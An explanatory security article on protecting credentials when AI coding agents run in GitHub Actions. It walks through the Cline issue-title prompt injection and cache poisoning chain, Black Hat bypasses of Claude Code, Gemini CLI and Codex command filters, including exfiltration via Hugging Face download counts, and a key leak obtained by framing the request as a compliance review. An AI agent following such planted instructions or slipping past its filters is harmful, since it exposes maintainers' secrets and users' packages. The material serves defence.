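Cline is a coding agent available as an editor extension and a command-line program. On December 21, 2025, its makers added a workflow in which Claude analysed and answered new GitHub issues. Rizwan (2026) states in *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, that any GitHub user could start Claude by opening an issue and that Claude could run shell commands.

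The workflow was otherwise tightly restricted. It ran in an ephemeral environment, and its job token could read the code and edit issues but not push changes. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* on his blog adnanthekhan that the model key was the only stored secret directly exposed in the run.

The way from this run to the publishing tokens was the build cache. GitHub stores the cache outside the runner, so it survives when the machine is destroyed. A workflow on the default branch can read and write that branch's cache even if its file never mentions caching. Cline's issue workflow and its nightly release workflow both ran there. Khan described a chain that started with a single issue:

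1. The attacker opens an issue with an instruction in the title. The workflow pastes the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude follows the instruction and installs a package that the attacker controls. The package runs its own code during installation, before the model has a chance to inspect it.
3. That code fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, and GitHub deletes the least recently used entries to make room.
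4. The code saves altered entries under the names that the release workflow will look for.
5. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the release workflow starts on a fresh machine and restores the altered entries. The attacker's code then runs next to the publishing tokens.

The third step was necessary because nobody can overwrite a cache entry, and the issue workflow did not have permission to delete one. GitHub had made this step much easier on November 20, 2025. Until then, it removed excess entries only once every 24 hours. Afterward, it removed them as soon as the cache exceeded its limit, so an attacker could empty and refill the cache within minutes, in one run.

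Khan tested the first part of the chain in a copy of the repository with his own model key, and Claude installed the package in every attempt. The release workflow fetches the attacker's code onto the second machine, so the chain requires neither an escape from a virtual machine nor a runner that outlives its job.

Cline also required a maintainer's approval for production releases and did not use the cache for them, but these protections could be bypassed. Nightly releases used the cache, and anyone who stole their tokens could publish a production version without approval. This was possible because the two marketplaces for editor extensions tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and because Cline published nightly and production versions under the same package name on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages.

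Khan reported the fault on January 1, 2026, and tried several times to reach Cline. He made it public on February 9. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the workflow and began to replace its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the editor extensions but deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed one still worked, although npm's management page for the organisation listed no active tokens. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. He told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

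On February 17, somebody used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project. The version was available for about eight hours. The theft did little harm, but whoever held the token could have used it to publish malware.

The public evidence does not show how the thief got the token. Khan noticed that in several failed nightly runs between January 31 and February 3, a cleanup step had failed without printing anything, which is unusual. His own published tool for cache attacks leaves the same trace, so someone had probably tampered with the cache. He considers the issue workflow the most obvious way in but says this is unclear. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method, and Rizwan describes only what an attacker could have done.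 Wang and colleagues' summary that a prompt injection led to the release is therefore plausible but unproven. The argument against relying on disposable machines holds even if that summary is wrong, because any code that ran in a default-branch workflow could have changed the cache in the same way.

Cline's fixes addressed different parts of the chain. The company removed the AI workflows and said any replacement would be read-only and have no shell. It stopped using the cache in every workflow that handles publishing credentials, and it replaced the permanent npm token with a temporary credential for each release. It also now tests whether old credentials have stopped working. Khan had also recommended separate package names and a separate publisher for nightly versions, so that a stolen nightly token could not publish a production release.

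Removing the cache from the release workflow probably has the smallest drawback of these measures. Khan estimates that it adds a few minutes to the build, and it blocks this attack chain even if the agent follows every instruction it reads. GitHub's read-only cache for `pull_request_target` runs addresses the technique only for that event, but Cline's agent ran in response to a new issue.

Destroying the runner protects the release only if the next runner does not load the attacker's files again. The maintainers of the example library should therefore have their release workflow download and build everything from scratch. They should also find anything else the workflow reuses from earlier runs, such as stored build results or container images, and check who can write to it.

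### Command filters are not isolation

Cline's agent had a general-purpose shell. Many harnesses offer a narrower command filter, which checks each command the model proposes and runs it, refuses it or asks a person to decide. Such a filter is useful, but unlike the isolation described above, it has to predict what a program will do from the text of the command. In an operating-system sandbox, the kernel allows or blocks each attempt to open a file or make a connection when the program makes it.

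At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Meged presented a series of attacks that exploited this difference. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that the flaws were in repositories owned by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which ran the vendors' default configurations. The most detailed account is *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on the talk.

Meged's attacks on Anthropic used tag mode, where Anthropic's defaults determine what the agent may do. Nobody is there to approve commands, so the harness approved some in advance, including a few git commands. A filter applied 23 checks to them, mostly for punctuation and other tricks that hide a second command inside the first. Meged instead found a git option that runs a program given by name. The filter treated the name as a harmless argument, git ran the program, and Meged got the workflow's secrets off the runner.

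Anthropic removed most shell commands. Meged then turned to a list of more than 40 commands that Claude Code treated as read-only and ran without asking for permission. Claude Code restricted the commands on a second, shorter list to the project's own files. One command that prints a file in reverse order was on the first list but not the second, so it could read any file on the runner, including the system's record of a process's environment variables, which contained the secrets. The workflow then published the output in its public summary.

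Anthropic first replied that this kind of file access was outside its threat model and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier. It closed the public summary, but the agent could still read the files, so Meged looked for another way to get the secret out. He found one in Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which could fetch pages from about 98 sites without asking for approval. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and see how often people download them. Meged created one repository for each possible character of a secret and had the agent request files from them in turn. He could then read the secret from the public download counts.

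INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) confirms the last of these flaws. Claude Code had approved Hugging Face by hostname alone, so it also trusted pages an attacker had created there. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163. By then it had issued three rounds of patches in about three months.

Meged told Help Net Security that each fix closed the specific hole and was neither inadequate nor lazy, but that it also showed where the new boundary was and therefore where to look next. He criticised paying a bounty for every bypass, since this lets a vendor consider the matter closed without changing the design. RyotaK found similar problems in the same harness. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* also starts from commands that Claude Code considered read-only, and describes eight ways to execute others without the user's approval.

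An operating-system sandbox would have stopped only some of Meged's attacks. If the kernel had confined the agent's commands to the project's files, the reversed printout would have failed whatever command the agent used. The git attack is harder to judge, because a program that git starts normally inherits git's environment variables and can read any secret in them without leaving the sandbox. In the Hugging Face attack, an approved tool contacted an approved site, so a network rule that allowed that site would also have let the request through. Isolation therefore protects a secret only if the secret is kept outside the sandbox and the sandbox's exceptions are safe.

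In the Gemini CLI attack, Google's action approved every tool call automatically and relied on a list of permitted commands. According to the notes, the harness checked commands when it registered the list but did not enforce the list when the agent ran one. Google had also removed the secrets from the environment of the process that ran the agent's commands, but the agent could still read them from the parent process, as in Guan's attack on Copilot. Anyone who could open an issue could therefore obtain the secrets and write access to the repository.

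Google treated this as a design fault. Its advisory of April 24, 2026, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* explains that when the program ran in CI, it also automatically trusted the project folder and loaded configuration and environment variables from it. Google changed that behaviour even though doing so could break existing workflows.

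Meged's attack on OpenAI's Codex also exploited steps that shared a job. OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues ran two Codex agents one after the other in the same working directory. The first read a stranger's issue and was supposed to have no tools. An ordinary program checked its answer, and the second agent then applied a label with a GitHub token. The program validated the answer correctly, but the first agent could also leave a file of project instructions, AGENTS.md, in the shared directory. The second agent loaded that file as trusted guidance.

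OpenAI added AGENTS.md to the files that Codex protects, which closes this route but leaves any unlisted file unprotected. It also made the sandbox read-only and moved the two agents into separate jobs, each with its own copy of the code. The first agent can no longer write to the directory where the second works, so this protection does not depend on a complete list of dangerous files.

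## Keeping secrets out of the agent's environment

The example library's review run still contains a model key, but a separate process can hold it instead of the agent. A hidden instruction can then steer the agent without reaching the key, so the second condition of the containment argument is not met.

### Where credentials sit during a job

A job often keeps the same credential in several places, so removing one copy may do little to protect it. According to GitHub, a prompt-injected agent with a shell can read configuration files, SSH keys, workflow logs and the system's records of running processes.

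| Place | How a credential gets there | What can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The workflow passes a secret to a step | The step's program and, normally, every program it starts |
| A parent process | The harness removes a variable from the agent's shell but keeps its own copy | Usually any process of the same user, and any tool that runs inside the parent |
| The runner program's memory | The runner needs the value to blank it out of the log | A process with administrator rights |
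| Home and temporary folders | Login steps for clouds and package registries save files there | Usually any process of the same user |
| Git settings | actions/checkout saves the job token for later git commands | Usually any process of the same user |

On GitHub's hosted machines, a job can get administrator rights without a password, so an ordinary step can read the runner's memory. In March 2025, attackers who had tampered with a popular action, tj-actions/changed-files, searched that memory for secrets and printed them in workflow logs.

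By default, actions/checkout saves the job token on the runner so that later steps can download or push code. The token is easy to overlook because the workflow file need not mention it. Version 6 moved it from the repository's own Git settings file to a separate file in the runner's temporary folder, where other steps can still read it. Maintainers can stop checkout from saving the token if no later step needs to log in to GitHub.

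A harness hides a secret if it blocks one route to the value but the agent's process can still get it. A secret is absent if nothing inside the agent's boundary can obtain it, whatever commands the attacker chooses. Only an absent secret makes the second condition false.

### A scrubbed shell and an open file reader

In June 2026, Microsoft described a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code action that exposed the model key to the agent's file-reading tool. When a workflow lets people without write access start the agent, the action automatically removes credentials from the environment of shell commands and can also run those commands in Bubblewrap, a Linux process sandbox. The file-reading tool had neither protection. It ran inside Claude Code's own process, which still had the key among its environment variables, and it could open the system's record of those variables.

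Microsoft tested this in a lab repository with the scrubbing switched on. A planted instruction got Claude to read the record and reveal the key despite two other defences. Claude was likely to refuse to print an obvious credential, and GitHub blanks out text that matches known key formats. The researchers presented the task as a compliance review and had Claude leave off the key's standard opening characters. The shortened key triggered neither defence, and an attacker could add the missing characters back.

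Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026. Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in version 2.1.128 by blocking the file-reading tool from opening some of the system's process records. The fix stops this attack, but the key is still in the process. Meged had read the same kind of record with a shell command that prints files in reverse, so each new tool that can read files needs the same restriction.

Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model probe the action for an hour without access to its code, but found nothing. They found the flaw after they gave the model the action's code and the obfuscated library underneath it. An attacker could do the same, since Anthropic publishes both.

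### A proxy that holds the key

A credential proxy is a trusted process that holds a secret and adds it to approved requests, so the agent never sees the secret. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends running the proxy outside the agent's security boundary. The agent sends a request without a credential, and the proxy checks the destination against a list, adds the credential and forwards the request. The proxy can also log every request it handles.

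Encryption makes this harder. Most programs encrypt a web request before sending it, so a proxy in the middle sees where the request is going but cannot insert anything. Anthropic describes three solutions:

- For model calls, the harness can send the request unencrypted to a nearby proxy, which adds the key and contacts the model provider.
- For a service such as a code host, the agent can use a tool that runs outside the boundary and makes the authenticated request there.
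- For other web services, the proxy can decrypt the traffic, add the credential and encrypt it again. The agent's environment then has to trust the proxy's certificate.

With a proxy that decrypts traffic, you don't need to write a tool for each service, but you have to manage the certificates, and some programs ignore proxy settings.

A proxy also needs isolation around the agent. *Credential proxy*, from the documentation for the secrets manager fnox, warns that a process running as the same user can ignore the proxy, read the program's settings or request the secret directly. It recommends running an untrusted agent in a container or virtual machine that blocks access to the credential store and allows outbound connections only through the proxy.

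### GitHub Agentic Workflows, component by component

GitHub's product for running agents in workflows, GitHub Agentic Workflows, combines a credential proxy with this kind of isolation. Maintainers describe the task in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns it into a GitHub Actions workflow. In strict mode, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of permitted sites. The compiled workflow divides the work among these components:

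| Component | What it holds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent container | No model key or GitHub token | Runs the harness and the model's commands |
| Firewall | The list of permitted sites | Forwards or refuses the agent's web traffic |
| Model API proxy | The model key | Adds the key to calls to the model |
| Tool gateway | The credentials of the tool servers | Starts each tool server in its own container and passes on permitted calls |
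| GitHub tool server | A GitHub token | Reads code, issues and pull requests for the agent |
| Write buffer | The changes the agent proposes | Stores them until the agent has finished |
| Detection job | No permission to write | Has a model check the stored changes for threats |
| Output jobs | Permission for the declared kinds of write | Apply the changes that pass |

The agent's container is the hardest part to close off, because a coding agent needs the compilers and other programs installed on the runner. GitHub's March account describes mounting the machine's whole file system read-only, covering selected folders with empty ones and confining the agent to that view. *Security Architecture* instead describes an agent that sees only some of the system folders but can read and write the home and temporary folders.

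The difference matters because login steps often save credentials in the home folder. Older documentation for the firewall alone, also titled *Security Architecture*, warned that an agent in this mode could read SSH and cloud keys there. It advised maintainers to keep secrets in environment variables, which the agent could also read. GitHub then relied on the firewall to stop secrets from leaving. The model proxy has since put the model key out of the agent's reach, but a maintainer who logs in to a cloud service before the agent starts may still leave credentials in a file the agent can read. GitHub advertises an agent with "0 secrets" but says custom steps and integrations need separate review.

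Keeping the model key out of the agent's container depends on the firewall, the tool gateway, the container software and the kernel. GitHub offers a preview that runs the agent in a microVM for stronger isolation.

### A pull request from a stranger

Suppose the example library's maintainers rebuild their review workflow on this system. The workflow still starts on pull_request_target and downloads only the library's own code. A stranger opens a pull request whose description contains an HTML comment telling the agent to find the model key and post it.

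1. The first job checks whether the stranger may start the agent. The maintainers have opened this check to everyone because they want reviews of outside contributions.
2. The second job cleans the description. It removes links to unapproved sites and turns HTML tags into text in parentheses. The hidden comment becomes visible text, so its instruction still reaches the model.
3. The agent's job starts on a fresh virtual machine. It gives the model key to the API proxy and a read-only GitHub token to the tool server, and then launches the agent's container.
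4. The agent asks the tool gateway for the changed lines. In a public repository, the gateway by default removes content from anyone who is not an owner, member or collaborator. The maintainers have lowered this threshold, because otherwise the agent could not see the stranger's change.
5. The model follows the instruction. The agent searches its variables and files, but the key is not there.
6. The agent writes a review, which the buffer stores. The job then replaces any exact copy of a known secret in the stored files.
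7. The detection job gives the stored review to a model that has instructions to look for threats. If it reports one, the workflow stops before anything reaches GitHub.
8. Otherwise, an output job with permission to comment posts the review.

The theft fails at the fifth step, even though the model followed the attacker's instructions. The publishing token and the cloud role were never in this workflow, and the job that ran the agent had no permission to comment.

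The maintainers had to weaken the gateway's author filter, but it is useful in other workflows. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* contrasts it with filters that look for suspicious wording, which attackers can evade by rephrasing. The author filter does not have to recognise an attack, because it checks who wrote the text. The maintainers of the example library could keep it at full strength if a trusted reviewer labelled each outside pull request as approved, but the reviewer would have to read every contribution before the agent did. The filter also acts only on what the agent requests through the gateway. The description of the pull request that starts the run goes through the cleaning step instead, so the maintainers should not count on the filter to remove an instruction there.

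### How hosted agents receive credentials

Some vendors run coding agents on their own machines, and customers still want those agents to install private packages or push code. OpenAI's Codex cloud removes secrets before the agent starts, according to *Agent approvals & security*. A setup phase installs the project's dependencies with access to the network and the customer's secrets. The agent phase then runs without the secrets and, by default, without internet access. Codex removes only the values that the customer stores as secrets, and ordinary environment variables remain available throughout the task, according to *Cloud environments*.

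Removing secrets after setup and before the agent starts protects a password that only the installation needs, unless the setup script saves the password in a file that the agent can read later. A malicious package could also read the password as it installs, before the model has done anything.

When Anthropic hosts a session of Claude Code on the web, it stores the customer's GitHub credential on its own servers, outside the virtual machine, which holds only a short-lived credential for that session. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that when the agent uses git, a proxy verifies the session credential, checks the contents of the request (for example, that a push goes only to the configured branch), and then attaches the real GitHub token. An attacker who steals the session credential therefore gets much less access than the GitHub token would give. Organisations that run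 these sessions on their own infrastructure must protect git credentials themselves.

The GitHub proxy does not cover credentials for other services, such as a database password that the agent's commands need as an environment variable. Customers can set these variables for a session, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*.

OpenAI similarly offers developers who build their own hosted agents vault credentials, whose real values stay outside the sandbox. It warns that code written by the agent can read environment variables (OpenAI). Developers who supply their own machines have to put one key on each machine so that it can connect to OpenAI. The agent's code can read that key too, but OpenAI doesn't let it authorise any API action except connecting environments.

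GitHub's Copilot agent was weaker at isolating secrets when Guan attacked it through its parent process. As their vendors describe them, Codex cloud's secrets and Claude's GitHub credential meet a stricter standard because the agent's process has no copy of them.

### Misusing a credential in place

A credential proxy adds the key to a request whether the agent is doing its job or following an attacker's instructions. The proxy can check the request's destination and the type of action, but these may be the same in both cases. GitHub warns that its model proxy does not authenticate callers inside the agent's container, so any program there can use the model at the maintainers' expense.

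An attacker gains far less from access through the proxy than from stealing the key, because that access ends with the run, while a stolen key works from anywhere until somebody revokes it. GitHub also limits spending by default to 1,000 credits ($10) per run and 5,000 credits ($50) per workflow in 24 hours. These limits should contain abuse of the proxy as long as they count every call through it, including calls the harness did not make.

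Data is harder to protect this way, as the GitLost attack showed. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when someone assigned an issue, and it could read the organisation's private repositories and post a comment. These permissions are reasonable for an agent that answers questions about a large project, but they would have been enough for the attack even if the GitHub token had stayed behind the gateway.

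Levi reported that the researchers claimed no code change could fix this. That is plausible if the fix has to make the model ignore every hidden instruction, but a maintainer can restrict the run's token to one public repository, so the agent has no private data to read. GitHub had already announced in March that it would add rules based on whether data is public or private. Such rules could let an agent keep its wider access if they stopped it from posting publicly after it read private data.

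An attacker may also want to change the project's code. Microsoft found an attempt to do this in a fork of a large documentation project, where a bot could search the repository, read files and open pull requests for anyone who posted an issue. An issue disguised as a request for diagnostic telemetry led the bot to add a hidden element to a documentation page. The element would have run the attacker's code in visitors' browsers and stolen their login sessions. The attacker did not need a token because the bot opened the pull request with its own permissions, but a person or an automated process still had to merge it. Microsoft believes the attacker was testing the method on the fork before using it elsewhere.

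Anthropic's git proxy limits this kind of damage by restricting which branch the agent can push to. It can't detect malicious code in the push, so someone still has to review the branch before merging it.

### What staged writes prevent and miss

GitHub's buffer addresses misuse by letting the agent request changes but not make them itself. Maintainers declare which kinds of change the agent may request, and GitHub's *Example* explains that the system blocks everything else before it reaches GitHub's API. An agent that may only comment cannot close an issue, even if a hidden instruction persuades it to try. By default, an agent can also create only one issue and close only one issue per run, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. These quotas prevent an attacker from flooding a project through the project's own agent, but they would not stop an attack like GitLost, which needed only one comment.

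Code changes get stricter treatment. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the agent's job exports its commits as a patch, a file that lists the changed lines, and a later job applies it to a new branch. By default, a run can open one pull request, with a patch of up to 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes. The pull request opens as a draft, and the agent cannot override that setting. Maintainers still have to review the code, because even a one-line change can be harmful.

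Some files, such as workflow files, dependency lists and the instruction files that agents load, get extra protection because they influence later runs. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about what happens by default when a patch changes one. According to *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the system refuses the patch, but according to a table in *Threat Detection*, it opens the pull request and adds a review requesting changes. Maintainers who want a refusal should therefore set the policy to "blocked".

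The checks on the text itself are weaker. The job that runs the agent searches for exact copies of known secrets, which catches a key printed by accident but would miss the shortened key in Microsoft's test. It also cannot recognise private source code as confidential.

The detection job can catch more because a model reads the proposed changes along with the workflow's original purpose. It looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection. If the check crashes, the workflow stops. A warning, which is less serious than a detected threat, lets a pull request through with a review requesting changes. But by default the detection job uses the same AI engine as the agent, and an attacker who can influence the agent's output can also try to write something the detection model will accept. GitHub lets maintainers add conventional scanners, which do not follow instructions in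 the text they examine but can miss a secret in an unfamiliar form.

None of these checks can ensure that a review is trustworthy. In the example library, a hidden instruction could make the agent praise a malicious change in an ordinary comment. The damage then depends on whether a maintainer trusts the comment or another workflow acts on it, as in the Prompt-to-Script attacks. GitHub recommends allowing the agent only to comment by default, not to approve or block pull requests.

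### What the separation costs

This design hardly restricts the library's review agent, which reads one change and posts one review. It restricts a bug-fixing agent more, because the system applies changes only after the agent finishes. The agent therefore cannot open a pull request, wait for the project's tests and correct its mistakes in the same run. Pull requests from these workflows also do not start the project's CI by default. Maintainers can change that by supplying another token for an output job, but then they have one more credential to protect.

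Keeping secrets from the agent also makes it harder to do work that depends on a private service. If tests need a database password as an environment variable, the agent cannot run them without being able to read the password. The maintainers can run those tests in a separate job, build a tool that performs only the necessary queries, or give the agent a test database with nothing valuable in it. Each takes more effort than adding a secret to the workflow file. GitHub describes a fundamental trade-off between security and utility for agents without secrets, and it affects coding agents most because they rely on broad access to the machine.

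## Limiting what a stolen credential can do

Sometimes a run needs a credential that its own commands can read, such as the database password for a set of tests. If that credential leaks, the damage depends on what the thief can do with it, which is the fourth condition of the containment argument. Maintainers can rarely make a stolen credential useless, but they can limit what it can do in advance.

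### Five limits on a credential

Five separate limits determine what a thief gains:

- **Actions:** what the credential allows, such as reading code or deleting a server.
- **Resources:** which repositories, packages or cloud accounts it works on.
- **Holder:** who may use it. Most credentials in CI are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them.
- **Run:** which runs can obtain it in the first place.
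- **Time:** when it stops working.

Tightening one limit on a credential doesn't tighten the others. A token that expires in ten minutes may still let a thief delete every repository a company owns. A thief can do little harm with a token that only reads one public repository, even if it never expires.

| Limit | Job token | Environment secret | Personal access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The permissions set in the workflow file or the repository's defaults | Whatever the credential's issuer allows | The permissions its owner chose when creating it |
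| Resources | One repository | Whatever the issuer allows | Chosen repositories, or everything its owner can reach |
| Holder | Anyone who has it | Usually anyone who has it | Anyone who has it |
| Run | The job that GitHub created it for | Jobs that name the environment and pass its rules | Any run that receives it |
| Time | The end of the job, with a maximum of 6 hours on GitHub's machines and 24 on the owner's | Whatever the issuer allows | Its expiry date, if it has one, or until someone revokes it |

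The job token has the best limits by default. According to @IT's *「GitHub Actions」のワークフローを監視、必要な最小権限を推奨するツールがパブリックβ版に* (2023), it could once read and write everything in the repository, except in runs from fork pull requests, but GitHub introduced finer permissions in 2021 and later made read-only the default for new repositories and organisations. Many older workflows kept write access they did not need, because changing the setting could break them. GitHub therefore released a tool that records a workflow's calls to GitHub and recommends the smallest set of permissions it needs. A single recording can miss a permission, since a workflow may take different steps when something fails, so a companion tool combines the results of several runs.

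An environment's rules decide which jobs receive a secret, but they have no effect once the secret has leaked. A thief can use a stolen production database password even if the maintainers kept it in a protected environment. Environments therefore mainly help with the first condition, whether the run gets the secret.

A personal access token lets whoever holds it act on GitHub as the person who created it. An older "classic" token works on every repository that person can reach, within broad categories of permission. Owners can restrict a newer fine-grained token to particular repositories and actions. Help Net Security reported that in the November 2026 campaign, which Aikido named wfx-loot, the attacker used tokens from 4,837 hijacked accounts to open test pull requests, including 10,431 to repositories that the account did not own. A token stolen from an outside collaborator can therefore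 expose a company's secrets.

### Exchanging an identity for a credential

OIDC federation would let the example library's maintainers delete the permanent cloud key that they use to deploy the website. (OIDC is short for OpenID Connect, a standard for signed statements of identity.) GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes the exchange, which would work as follows for the library:

1. In their cloud account, the maintainers create a role that can only update the website's files. They add a trust rule that specifies which GitHub workflows may take on the role.
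2. The deployment job starts. Its workflow file gives it permission to request an identity token.
3. A step in the job requests the token from GitHub. GitHub returns a signed list of claims about the run, including its repository, its branch, its workflow file and the event that started it.
4. The step sends this token to the cloud provider, which verifies GitHub's signature and compares the claims with the trust rule.
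5. If the claims match, the provider returns a temporary credential for the role.

The identity token only has to last long enough to be exchanged for a cloud credential, and the one in GitHub's example expires 300 seconds after GitHub issues it. The cloud provider sets the cloud credential's lifetime without being told when the job ends, so the credential can outlast the job, although GitHub describes it as lasting only for the job. The default on Amazon's cloud is one hour, so a credential issued at the start of a 12-minute job would stay valid for 48 minutes after the job ends.

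Package registries use the same kind of exchange for releases and call it trusted publishing. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, recommended it in September 2025 to projects whose permanent tokens had leaked through malicious GitHub workflows (PyPI, 2025). PyPI had found no compromised accounts, but it invalidated the tokens.

Federation leaves no permanent key to steal. However, an attacker who controls a command inside the deployment job can still request an identity token and exchange it for temporary credentials.

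### Trust rules that admit the wrong run

Most trust rules rely on a claim called the subject, a string that GitHub assembles from facts about the run. By default it contains the owner and the repository, followed by the environment if the job names one. If the job doesn't name one, the subject ends with a marker for pull request events, or with the branch or tag for other events.

A rule that checks too little of this string admits runs that the maintainers never had in mind:

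| What the trust rule checks | Runs that can take on the role |
|---|---|
| Only that GitHub signed the token | Any workflow in any GitHub repository |
| The owner | Any workflow in any of the owner's repositories |
| The repository | Any workflow in that repository |
| The repository and its default branch | Any workflow on that branch, except in jobs that name an environment or that a pull request event started |
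| The repository and an environment | Any job that names the environment and passes its rules |
| The repository, an environment and a shared deployment workflow | Only jobs that also use that deployment workflow |

In every row, the job also needs permission to request an identity token.

A rule that checks the default branch may admit more workflows than intended. Suppose the example library deploys its website from that branch and also has an agent that sorts new issues. GitHub runs issue workflows on the default branch, so both runs have the same subject and the cloud provider cannot use it to tell them apart. The issue workflow may well have permission to request an identity token, because Anthropic's action uses one to obtain its own access to GitHub. The same permission allows tokens for other recipients, because the step that requests a token also chooses its audience, the claim that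 names the intended recipient. A hidden instruction could therefore make the agent request a token addressed to the cloud provider and use it to take on the deployment role.

For the same reason, the audience cannot identify a run. A workflow in someone else's repository can request the same audience, even though GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* suggests checking it to admit only one organisation's workflows. The audience defaults to the web address of the repository's owner. Checking it is still useful because it stops an attacker from using a token meant for one service to access another.

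Checking the environment separates deployment from issue sorting. However, the default subject then leaves out the branch, so the environment's own rules have to restrict which branches can use it. If the environment has no rules, anyone who can push a workflow file can name the environment in that file and obtain the role. Maintainers can also customise the subject to include the path of a reusable workflow, a shared file that other workflows call. If few people can change the repository containing that file, a thief with write access to the library can call the deployment workflow but cannot rewrite its steps.

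If an organisation gives up its name on GitHub, somebody else can register it and create a repository whose runs have the old subject. Repositories created after July 15, 2026 therefore include permanent owner and repository numbers in the subject. Older repositories keep the previous format until their owners opt in, rename the repository or transfer it. GitHub Enterprise Server does not have this protection.

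### Twelve minutes against ninety days

Suppose one token works only during a 12-minute job and another works for 90 days. The second token lasts 10,800 times as long, but it is not necessarily thousands of times more dangerous.

That would be roughly right if a thief tried the token at a random moment in the 90 days, but thieves choose when to act. The theft succeeds only if the token stays valid long enough for the thief to use it. If a token lasts *L* minutes, and the thief steals it at a random point in that period and needs *n* minutes to use it, the chance that enough time remains is 1 − *n*/*L*, or zero if *n* is greater than *L*.

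| Time the thief needs | 12-minute token | 90-day token |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 95.8% | More than 99.9% |
| 6 minutes | 50% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 day | 0% | 98.9% |
| 30 days | 0% | 66.7% |

The short lifetime fully protects the credential from a thief who needs a day to use it, but it lowers the chance of success by only about four percentage points for a program that needs 30 seconds.

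Attackers can act within seconds. StepSecurity, which sells protection for CI, describes a May 2026 campaign called Megalodon in which one attacker added malicious workflows to more than 5,500 repositories in six hours, about one every four seconds. Trend Micro analysed a malicious version of the Python package elementary-data that called Amazon's cloud as it ran to list and collect more secrets, which left almost no time between theft and use.

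Malicious code inside the job can also extend the job token's lifetime by keeping the job running, because the token expires when the job ends. Unless the maintainers have set a time limit, a 12-minute job on GitHub's machines can last six hours, which reduces the ratio between the two lifetimes from 10,800 to 360. If the workflow loads the malicious code on every run, the attacker gets a new token each time.

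### tj-actions: most of the leaked tokens expired

In the March 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, short token lifetimes prevented a good deal of harm. Tens of thousands of repositories depended on the action, but the security firm Endor Labs estimated that only 218 of them leaked secrets, according to The Hacker News. Most of these secrets were job tokens that expired when the run ended. The rest included a few dozen credentials for Amazon's cloud, npm and the container image registry Docker Hub.

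Expiry worked well here partly because stealing a secret printed in a log is slow, and someone has to find the log and copy the token before the job finishes. In an earlier attempt on a more valuable target, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the same attacker's code specifically fetched the job token. The attacker is believed to have obtained one that could write to a Coinbase repository. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found that the attacker could not use Coinbase's secrets or publish its packages.

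The wider attack depended on a credential that had not expired. The attackers first tampered with another action, reviewdog/action-setup, which ran indirectly in tj-actions' CI. There they stole a personal access token belonging to the tj-actions bot account. According to Unit 42, they used its write access to add a malicious commit disguised as the work of an update bot, then moved the project's version tags to that commit. A tag is a movable label for a commit, so workflows that referenced an existing version received the malicious code.

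Since November 9, 2026, GitHub (2026) has offered a preview feature that scans the logs of completed runs for credentials in known formats and alerts the repository's owners. The job token has normally expired before the scan starts, so the alerts matter most for permanent keys. An owner who revokes a key within the hour may still stop a thief who searches logs by hand, but is too late to stop a program that used the key during the run.

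### Trivy: a rotation with a gap

The normal response to a stolen credential is rotation, which means replacing the credential and revoking the old one. A project with several stolen credentials can easily rotate them in the wrong order. Aqua Security lost control of the releases of Trivy, its widely used vulnerability scanner, twice in March 2026.

An automated attacker called hackerbot-claw stole a personal access token through a workflow that used pull_request_target. According to Snyk, on March 1 the attacker used the token to make the repository temporarily private, delete releases and publish a malicious editor extension, and it also took more credentials from the project's CI. Aqua disclosed the incident and began rotating its secrets.

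On March 19, an attacker with valid credentials published a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also moved 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's main GitHub action, and seven tags of a second action, to code that stole secrets from the runs that used them. Itay Shakury of Aqua told The Hacker News that the earlier credential rotation "wasn't atomic, and attackers may have been privy to refreshed tokens". Aqua's explanation is unconfirmed because nobody has publicly identified the credential used in this second attack.

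A rotation is atomic if a thief can never use an old credential to obtain a new one. Suppose a thief holds the example library's publishing token and another token that can change its workflows. If the maintainers replace the publishing token before revoking the other one, the thief can add a workflow that reads the replacement. Before issuing new credentials, the maintainers should therefore revoke every credential that may have leaked and remove any code the attacker left. Releases stop in the meantime, which is probably why projects prefer to replace tokens one at a time. After the second attack, Aqua said that it was locking down all automated actions and tokens.

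The theft seems to have spread to other companies quickly. About four days after the March 19 attack, the security firm Sysdig found an identical credential stealer in two GitHub actions maintained by Checkmarx, which also sells security tools. According to The Hacker News (2026), Sysdig believes the attackers probably got in with credentials stolen through Trivy. Trend Micro reports that later in the same campaign, attackers used stolen npm tokens to take over the package for Bitwarden's command-line password manager. A victim that takes a week to rotate its secrets may already have passed the attack on to its own users.

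### wfx-loot: temporary access made permanent

The wfx-loot campaign began on November 10, 2026. Aikido found that the malicious script ran in at least 1,835 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. A later count in Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives about 1,970 confirmed cases. Both figures cover only publicly visible cases, and neither measures how often the attacker went on to enter a cloud account.

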